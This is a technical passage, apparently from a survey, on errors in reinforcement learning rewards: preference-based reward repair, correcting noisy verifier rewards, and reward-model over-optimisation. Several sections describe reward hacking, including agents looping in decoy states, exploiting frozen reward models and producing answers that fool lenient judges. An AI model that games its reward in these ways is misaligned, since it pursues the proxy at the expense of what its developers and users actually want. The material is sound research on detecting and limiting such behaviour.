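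PBRR also did well with proxies meant to break the over-optimism assumption. In the tomato task, for example, it repaired a proxy that penalised visits to a third of the tomatoes, though it needed more preferences. The pandemic test is less convincing because its proxy is still over-optimistic by the paper's own definition. The proxy cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of the correct size, which raises the reward.

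### What the regret theorem covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of result about PBRR. The first limits cumulative regret, the total shortfall of the policies used to collect feedback. Over T rounds, this regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so running four times as many rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round.

The theorem assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also requires an extra exploration step. Before each comparison, the algorithm works out which policies could still be the best and finds the pair it is most uncertain about. It uses a comparison with the reference policy only if that would be informative enough relative to this pair, with the threshold set by a constant C₁ ≥ 1. Otherwise, it compares the pair.

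In the main experiments, the researchers set C₁ to 0, which removes this step, because they could not calculate the set of possible best policies for complex rewards represented by neural networks. The theorem therefore does not cover the tested version, which could not satisfy the bound in general. Cumulative regret counts both policies in each comparison, so a reference policy that is always worse than the best adds the same amount of regret every round, and the total grows in proportion to T. This regret comes from collecting feedback, and the final policy can still be good.

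The researchers tested the version with the exploration step on three random tasks, each with six states and 729 possible policies. In the second half of the 50,000 training rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. They had to use a much smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, because with the theorem's margin the algorithm would not have ruled out any policies in a feasible number of rounds.

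### A guarantee of matching the reference policy

The second result does apply to C₁ = 0. If the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward.

The proof uses the regret of individual runs. A policy that is optimal for the corrected reward has zero regret under that reward, so none of its runs is worse under that reward than a run from the reference policy. If the policy has not changed since the last round, people have already compared its runs with those of the reference. The corrected reward is consistent with all their answers, so the policy's runs are also no worse under the true reward. Averaging over the runs gives the result.

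Each step needs a strong assumption:

- People judge complete runs by their regret under the true reward and never make a mistake.
- They compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other.
- The corrected reward agrees with every preference.
- The program finds an optimal policy for the corrected reward.

The experiments did not meet these conditions. They used noisy labels based on total reward, a limited sample of runs, and PPO-trained policies that may not be optimal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would judge complete runs by regret.

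Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy. With a randomly initialised reference, it guarantees no more than random behaviour. It also doesn't show that the agent's policy will ever stop changing.

### Errors that the preferences do not reveal

Many corrections can fit the same preferences. Some differences between them are harmless, such as a potential-based term, but others change what the agent does.

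Suppose the correction in the four-state example lowers the reward at D by 0.15, as before, but also adds 0.45 for moving from A to B and subtracts 0.5 for moving from B to G. The last two changes cancel along the route A–B–G, because 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so comparing that route with staying in D can't reveal them. The extra terms in PBRR's loss don't penalise them either. But the correction subtracts nothing for moving from B back to A, so, as with the earlier unpenalised bonus, the agent earns more by moving back and forth between A and B than by finishing.

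PBRR's loop can expose this error, because the next agent will move back and forth and a person will prefer almost any run that reaches the goal. An error that makes a good option look unattractive is harder to find. In the one-step task, suppose the true reward of Y is 6 instead of 4. After the first comparison, the agent chooses X, which has a corrected reward of 7 and a true reward of 5. People prefer X to the reference R, the corrected reward also ranks X above R, and the loss discourages any further change. The agent never tries Y, although Y is the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which PBRR without the extra exploration step beats the reference policy but never finds the best policy.

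Limiting the length of the runs can also hide an error. With the correction that lowers the reward at D by 0.15 and the goal reward by 0.5, a 20-step run in D earns about 0.44 and A–B–G earns 0.45, so the corrected reward narrowly ranks the two runs correctly. But an agent that can stay in D indefinitely earns 0.5 there and prefers it to the goal.

A correction may also hold only for behaviour similar to the runs that people compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds and more training steps. The new policies reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Longer training improved the pandemic result and did no harm in traffic, but in the insulin task, training for many more steps than PBRR had used during the repair eventually reduced the true return. The researchers therefore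 recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Longer training would require new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes.

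## Correcting random errors in the reward

A reward can express the right goal and still contain errors. A sensor may misread a robot's speed, or an automatic grader may reject a correct answer. In these cases the designer only needs a better estimate of the correct reward, and does not have to rethink the goal as they would if the reward were wrong by design.

The pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Zero-mean noise averages out over many observations. Label flips at fixed rates turn some passes into fails and some fails into passes regardless of the state or output, so they shift the average reward by a predictable amount. Errors that depend on the state or output favour some behaviours over others, and neither averaging nor a fixed correction removes them.

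### Averaging away zero-mean noise

Suppose the sensor in the four-state example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the goal reward. A Q-learner with a learning rate of ½ moves its estimate halfway towards each new reward, so its estimate for entering G keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The agent passes these errors back to its estimates for A.

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fit a separate model to the observed rewards and train the agent on its predictions. In a task small enough to store each prediction in a table, the prediction is the average of the rewards seen so far for the same transition. After 25 visits to G, this average has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a single reward.

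The agent's value target is r + γV(s′), which has a variance of

Var(r) + Var(γV(s′)) + 2Cov(r, γV(s′))

Replacing r with the average divides the first and last terms by N, so the total falls unless the covariance is negative. The covariance is zero if the reward depends only on the state and action.

An average over identical transitions is unbiased, but a model whose inputs don't distinguish different transitions lowers variance at the expense of adding bias. Suppose the estimator's only input is the state the agent is leaving, and the agent flips a fair coin in every state. At B, the estimator predicts a reward of 0.5 for both moves. The estimated value of entering G is then 0.5, and that of returning to A is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.97. The true values under this policy are 1 and 0.47. Romoff and colleagues therefore match the inputs to the task. Simulated robots lose reward for using large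 motor forces, so their estimator needs the action as an input, while the state alone is adequate for the Atari games they tested.

On four simulated robot tasks without noise, the estimator performed 8% worse on average than the better of two PPO baselines that trained on the observed rewards. With Gaussian noise, it performed 29% better than that baseline at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 176% better at 0.4.

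These percentages divide the gain by the baseline's lead over a random policy, so they become very large when the baseline has learned almost nothing. When random numbers replaced 40% of the rewards, the average gain was 557%, but one task gained 2,044% and the other three gained between 35% and 110%. When zeros replaced rewards instead, the estimator made little difference on average until 90% of the rewards were missing.

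### Correcting flips at known rates

Averaging can't remove an error in the average itself. Let r* be the true reward, either 0 or 1, and let r be the observed one. If a is the false-positive rate and b is the false-negative rate, a wrong result earns an average of a and a correct result earns an average of 1 − b. Both cases fit one formula:

E[r | r*] = a + (1 − a − b)r*

Solving for r* gives the corrected reward:

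r̂ = (r − a)/(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the denominator is 0.6. A pass becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17.

| True result | Average observed reward | Average corrected reward | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

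The averages are now right, but the variance has risen by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. The correction adds no information about any single result. It widens the gap between correct and wrong results from 0.6 to 1 and increases the noise by the same proportion. As a + b approaches 1, the corrected rewards become extreme. With a = b = 0.45, a pass becomes 5.5 and a fail becomes −4.5.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) applied this correction from supervised learning to reinforcement learning and called the corrected reward a surrogate reward. For more than two reward levels, they inverted a matrix of flip probabilities. They proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the optimal policy if the flip probabilities are known. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed rises by the same factor as the variance, which is 1/(1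 − a − b)² for a binary reward.

When the rates are unknown, their program stores the observed rewards for each state and action, takes the most common one as the true reward, and counts the observations that differ from it. If an action has produced seven passes and three fails, the program treats a pass as the true reward and records three false negatives. Pooling these counts over all states and actions gives estimates of a and b.

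Voting works only if the true reward is the same on every visit, because otherwise the program can't separate errors from real variation. It also needs repeated visits and a majority of correct observations. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the correction is still possible in principle, but most correct results appear as fails, so the vote gives the wrong answer for them.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks and several Atari games. Across five of the games, PPO with estimated flip rates scored 85% higher on average than PPO with the noisy rewards at a noise level of 0.1, and 81% higher at 0.3. At 0.3, the correction raised the score from 920 to 4,094 in *Carnival* but lowered it from 409 to 262 in *Seaquest*. On pole balancing, averaging the noisy rewards without correcting them generally failed to produce the best policy.

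### When fixed flip rates do no harm

In a task with one action and one reward, such as writing an answer to a question, the expected observed reward is a + (1 − a − b)p, where p is the chance of being correct. As long as a + b is below 1, the policy with the highest p also has the highest expected observed reward. The correction therefore shifts and rescales the reward without changing which policy is best.

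GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction. In the earlier group, where one of the four answers passed, the corrected rewards are 1.5 for the pass and −0.17 for each fail, but the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. Without the division by the standard deviation, the correction would multiply every advantage by 1.67, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

When episodes vary in length, the flips can change the best policy because the agent can collect an average reward of a on every step, as with the constant bonus considered earlier. In the four-state example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, entering G earns 0.7 on average and every other move earns 0.1. The direct route A–B–G then returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, while wandering forever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent does better by never entering G. With b = 0.3, any false-positive rate above 0.07 would have the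 same effect. Correcting the rewards restores the average returns to 0.9 for the direct route and 0 for wandering.

False negatives alone would not cause this problem. If a = 0, the flips multiply every expected reward by 1 − b, which leaves the best policy unchanged at any episode length.

### Taking the most likely reward instead of the average

A designer can also avoid estimating the flip rates by using the most common recorded reward instead of the average. This gives the true reward if it is recorded more often than any other value, even though the average is biased. In the four-state example, the average reward for entering G is 0.7, but the most common reward is 1.

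*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) applies this idea to continuous rewards. The method divides the reward range into intervals and trains a network to predict which interval the observed reward will fall into, given the state, action and next state. If an observation falls outside the most likely interval, the method shifts it by the distance between its own interval and the most likely one. The loss gives more weight to predictions that are many intervals away from the observation, so that rare high rewards still affect what the network learns.

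This basic version requires the number of intervals the noise acts on. The general version, GDRC, trains several networks with different numbers of intervals. Their prediction loss rises with the number of intervals up to the true number and then levels off, so the program looks for the point where the loss levels off. It also updates the reward range from the last 20 rounds of training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, this gave an average return of 2,698, compared with 1,668 when the program kept all earlier rewards.

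In the main tests, noise moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of rewards into another interval at random. Combining these noise levels with 6, 10 or 16 intervals on four simulated robot tasks gave 48 settings, each run 50 times. GDRC's return was the highest, or within 5% of the highest, in 44 settings. The estimator from Romoff and colleagues, the best baseline that needed no prior information about the noise, did this well in 12.

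The surrogate-reward method did worse than plain PPO on two of the tasks, even when it received the true flip probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that it loses information because it corrects each reward without using the state. On Pendulum, a simpler control task, GDRC did best among the methods that needed no prior information.

The main tests suited GDRC, which uses the most common reward. Even with 70% noise and only six intervals, 30% of the observations stayed in the true interval, while each of the others received 14% on average. GDRC's lead was smaller with continuous noise of the kinds Romoff and colleagues had used. It won or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 7 for their estimator. In all these tests, the noise depended only on the true reward. If a sensor usually mistook D for the goal, the most common reward in D would be wrong too.

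### Whether noise slows training or lowers its ceiling

Even when fixed flip rates leave a language model's best policy unchanged, they can affect how quickly GRPO finds it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the share w of a language model's answers that are wrong. With a learning rate η and an observed reward whose standard deviation is s, this share changes at the rate

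dw/dt = −η(1 − a − b)w²(1 − w)²/s

w shrinks towards zero if a + b is below 1 and grows towards one if a + b is above 1. Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems showed the same boundary.

The model also predicts that false negatives slow training most near the end. Without them, w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so reducing the remaining errors tenfold takes about 3.2 times as long. With them, w falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as long. In both cases, the model being trained must give some correct answers at the start.

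El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach a less favourable result because they include a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If that policy is correct with probability p₀, the success rate p settles where

p = 1/(1 + [(1 − p₀)/p₀] × exp(−(1 − a − b)/(βs)))

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and s is again the standard deviation of the observed reward. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so it lowers the final success rate. For p₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate settles at about 68% with clean rewards and 46% with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. With β = 0.1, it settles above 99.9% in both cases. The two theories therefore agree when the penalty is weak, and a developer using a strong penalty can offset the noise by reducing β.

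The same paper estimates the flip rates of existing reward models and corrects for them during training. It reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

### Two corrections for verifiers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) bypass GRPO's normalisation because it would cancel the correction to the reward. Their backward correction uses the corrected reward r̂ directly as each answer's weight in the update. Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b, and weights answers that pass by b and answers that fail by b − 1. With b = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8.

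To estimate b, a small language model rechecks a random sample of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. Suppose the verifier accepts 40 of 100 answers. The language model rechecks 20 of the 60 rejected answers and finds that 4 are correct, which suggests 12 false negatives in total. The estimate of b is then 12/(12 + 40), or about 0.23.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Rules plus rechecking" accepts the rechecked answers as correct but does not change the weights.

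| Model | Before training | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules plus rechecking | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the uncorrected rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points on every model, but removing bias may not be the reason. Its weights equal the observed reward minus the constant 1 − b. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so under the paper's assumptions the uncorrected rewards already give an average gradient in the right direction. The correction also replaces GRPO's normalisation. For example, when every answer in a group fails, GRPO makes no update, while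 the forward correction makes all the answers less likely. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of replacing the normalisation from any effect of removing bias.

### Errors that favour particular answers

Using fixed rates assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 5% of most wrong ones, but accepts 90% of wrong answers that open with a certain phrase. If 6% of wrong answers use the phrase at first, the overall false-positive rate is about 10%, which looks tolerable. But a wrong answer with the phrase passes more often than a correct answer without it, so training makes the phrase more common and the overall rate rises. Correcting with the average rates does not help, because correct answers then get an average reward of 1 and wrong answers with the phrase get about 1.33.

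Real judges make errors of this kind. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. They also simulated a verifier that always gave the same answer the same mark, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45% depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training reduced the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9. The correction can therefore help when its assumptions fail, although in this test too it changed GRPO's normalisation.

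Two papers reach opposite conclusions about how much noise training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of answers, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. With clean rewards, the model passed an average of 89.0% of the tests on 90 validation problems. This score stayed within one percentage point at noise rates up to 20%, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40%. These results are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

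Inverting the rewards of a whole group is a mild form of noise because it exactly reverses every advantage. When 10% of groups are inverted, the average update still points in the right direction but is 80% of its normal size. Independent errors did more damage at the same rate.

| What each 10% error inverts | Training runs | Final validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 4 | 0.884 |
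| All tests for a whole group | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test for a whole group | 2 | 0.881 |
| All tests for one answer | 2 | 0.863 |
| One test for one answer | 2 | 0.852 |

Flipping each answer's reward independently can do more harm than inverting the rewards of a whole group. When all eight answers in a group fail every test, inverting the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so GRPO makes no update. If each result instead flips independently with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that at least one flips. If exactly one flips, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and training reinforces a wrong answer picked at random.

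*VIMPO* (2026) describes an algorithm that offers a partial remedy for such noise. Its update is not directly proportional to each answer's reward. When 25% of the rewards were flipped in mathematics training, both VIMPO and GRPO got worse, but VIMPO kept an advantage on every benchmark.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mistakes in the answer key, which stay the same each time the model sees a problem. Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from a key whose answers were all meant to be wrong as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked the wrong key with language models and by hand, and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. After they removed these, training on the wrong key gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on a clean one, and no higher than rewarding the model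 just for putting its answer in a box.

The wrong answers in the key came from the model being trained, so it could easily reproduce them. It earned 149% more reward on average than with the clean key, and its answers became less varied. On problems with a wrong answer in the key, the verifier consistently rejects the correct answer and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the corrected examples instead of the originals gave 5.7–12.1% higher accuracy. The forward correction from Cai and colleagues did not reliably help on the uncorrected data. It also failed to help in mathematics when half of the answer key was wrong, even when given the true noise rate.

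The measured losses differ less than the titles of the two papers suggest. With 10% of the answer key wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5%, while Plesner and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points at the same rate of group errors. The tasks and models also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of repeated errors. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors can depend on the answer, but they did not simulate lasting blind spots in a verifier. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. There was only one training run per judge, and the judges differ in both how often they err and which answers they misjudge.

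## Replacing the environment reward, and what strong optimisation does to its errors

Many tasks have no usable environment reward. Nobody can write a program that correctly scores a summary or how well a table was cleaned, but people can compare two attempts. The developer can then fit a reward model m to these comparisons and train the agent on m alone.

Replacing the environment reward leaves nothing else in the training reward to counteract mistakes in the learned model m. Under augmentation, a designer can make the weight λ small enough for the environment reward to outweigh those mistakes. Learning only a correction at least keeps the given reward as a starting point.

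In the four-state example, suppose the designer raises the score of G to its correct value of 1 and leaves the others unchanged, with m(B) = 0.5 and m(D) = 0.8. The direct route A–B–G now returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while staying in the decoy D returns 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The score of 0.8 is a good estimate of D's true value, 0.81, but an agent that receives it as a reward on every step collects a discounted total ten times as large.

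Correcting m(D) to 0 would not be enough to solve the problem, because moving back and forth between A and B would still return 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63. A reward model that replaces the environment reward has to output the reward each step should earn. If it instead scores how promising each state looks, it will give too much reward to an agent that lingers.

A language model usually receives one score for a finished answer, so it can't collect the same score repeatedly. The reward model's errors still matter because training makes the answers it overrates more common.

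### Learning games and movements from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers trained several reward networks on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the agent maximised the networks' average score. They used the true reward to evaluate the agents and, in some runs, to generate labels in place of a person.

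On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their learning was less stable. With 1,400 generated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to high reward. The Atari games were harder. In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, agents trained with 3,300 generated labels matched or approached those trained on the true reward, but in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, agents trained with generated labels never did as well as those trained on the true reward. Agents trained with human labels usually did about as well as those trained with generated ones or slightly worse, though each of these results comes from a single run.

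The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons that one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. Hiding the ends also keeps the arbitrary zero point of the learned rewards from changing which policy is best.

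A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations by an expert player. The agent first imitated the demonstrations, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. It beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. The next table compares its average game scores with those of a similar agent trained on the true reward. The labels for these runs came from the game score.

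| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Beamrider* | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Q\*bert* | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Enduro* | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Breakout* | 85 | 310 |
| *Seaquest* | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents in the last column received the true reward on every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' experience. Preferences also convey little about the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points gets the same losing label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100. In *Seaquest*, the reward model did not capture how much more the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

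Human labels introduced a different kind of error. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator penalised deaths, although the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart.

### Freezing the reward model

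Both teams collected comparisons throughout training and tested what happened when they didn't. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, some *Pong* agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* it did much worse. The score from the reward model kept rising while the game score collapsed. The model had been good enough for the agent that trained alongside it, but the new agent exploited errors that the comparisons had not corrected.

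As in reward repair, continued labelling helps because each new agent shows people the behaviour that the current model overrates. In the four-state example, the first comparisons would lower D's score, and the next ones would lower B's.

As in reward repair, a good state can wrongly receive a low score without anyone noticing. Continued labelling also doesn't help when the labels are wrong, as they were when the annotators preferred hitting the ball to scoring.

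The method needs people throughout training. At the rate of 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, or about five seconds each, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. Their annotators labelled new clips roughly every six hours. The agent took about 1.2 million steps in between, so it had plenty of time to exploit an error before anyone saw it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Tasks that are harder to judge than these, such as comparing two long programs, take far more than five seconds per label.

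### A small average error can cost the whole return

Developers usually test a reward model on data that resemble its training data. Reinforcement learning then changes the data, because the policy moves towards whatever the model scores highly.

Suppose a reward model for the four-state example is right except that it gives D a score of 0.8, and only 1% of the transitions in its training data end in D. Its average error is 0.008. The policy that maximises this model's reward stays in D forever, so its true return is 0 and its regret is 0.9, the maximum in this example. If only 0.1% of the transitions end in D, the average error falls to 0.0008 but the regret is still 0.9. However low a developer sets the limit on average error, a reward model can meet it on some training data and still produce the worst possible policy.

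A guarantee is possible if the training data stay fixed and include every transition. Let p be the smallest share that any transition has in the data, and let ε be the average absolute error. No single error can be larger than ε/p. For any policy, the return under m therefore differs from the true return by at most ε/(p(1 − γ)), and since this can raise one policy and lower another,

regret ≤ 2ε/(p(1 − γ))

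With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2,000ε, so it guarantees regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below 0.00005. A language model has so many possible answers that almost all of them have a share of zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

Experiments on language models have led to the same distinction. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset from the performance of a policy trained with that model.

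Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this shift to define reward hacking. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. The definition excludes rewards that were uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy, and it sets a clear threshold for failure.

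They checked it on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks described in the section on reward repair, and on a language model trained with a learned reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. After unrestricted training, the correlation broke down and the true return fell below that of the reference policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But the trained agent learns to stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, which human drivers almost never do, so the correlation is based on almost no examples of that behaviour.

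### How the true score rises and then falls

Measuring this effect precisely with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined the true objective. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

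They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy had moved. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the initial one. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

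With d = √KL, and a gold score of 0 for the initial policy, the results fitted two formulas:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the selected answers have higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

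Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

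Two kinds of error produce this curve. The first is random noise in the proxy. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any proxy gain that is real is

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, half of each gain in the proxy score is real. This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

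They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the predicted gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further model contributes less. This estimate assumes that every new model has the same α and β and that the distances are additive, and it was not tested experimentally. Because α stays the same, retraining does not reduce the loss from random noise.

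The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a learned reward model, so it and the proxies may share mistakes that human judges would catch. The curves also don't measure any difference between what the labels reward and what people want.

### What later studies confirm and revise

The same rise and fall occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. It also reports that generative reward models, which write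 out a judgement instead of returning only a number, do not necessarily resist over-optimisation better when they can reason more.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study had found no clear formula. They treat optimisation as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may use, the average gain in true reward is at most

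σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The gold score initially grows with √K because of the first term. The second term sets a ceiling that more optimisation can't raise, because the comparisons contain limited information about which answers are best. K should therefore grow roughly as fast as log M. The ceiling rises slowly with more data. In its simplest form, √(log M), 500 times as much data raises it by about 40%, from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000.

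They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies when labels were error-free, but log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better with noisy labels. The experiments firmly establish that the benefit of more data diminishes quickly, but the exact formula is less certain.

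The theory explains the rise in true reward and its ceiling better than the later fall. It shows that a proxy can reach this ceiling, up to a constant factor, by scoring each answer with its expected true reward given the comparisons. On average, gains in this proxy's score are matched by gains in true reward, so optimising it harder does no harm. A neural network trained on the same comparisons lacks this property for unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, so the formula still needs testing with full training runs and human labels.

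### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

The usual safeguard in language-model training is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model, which serves as the reference policy:

average of m − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Training settled at a smaller KL divergence, so the policy stayed closer to where it started, but the gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

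In tasks with many steps, a penalty on action probabilities can miss large changes in behaviour. Suppose the reference policy in the four-state example has a 10% chance of leaving D at each step, and the trained policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices is about 0.07 per step, but the average stay in D grows from 10 steps to 100. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same problem in the insulin task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

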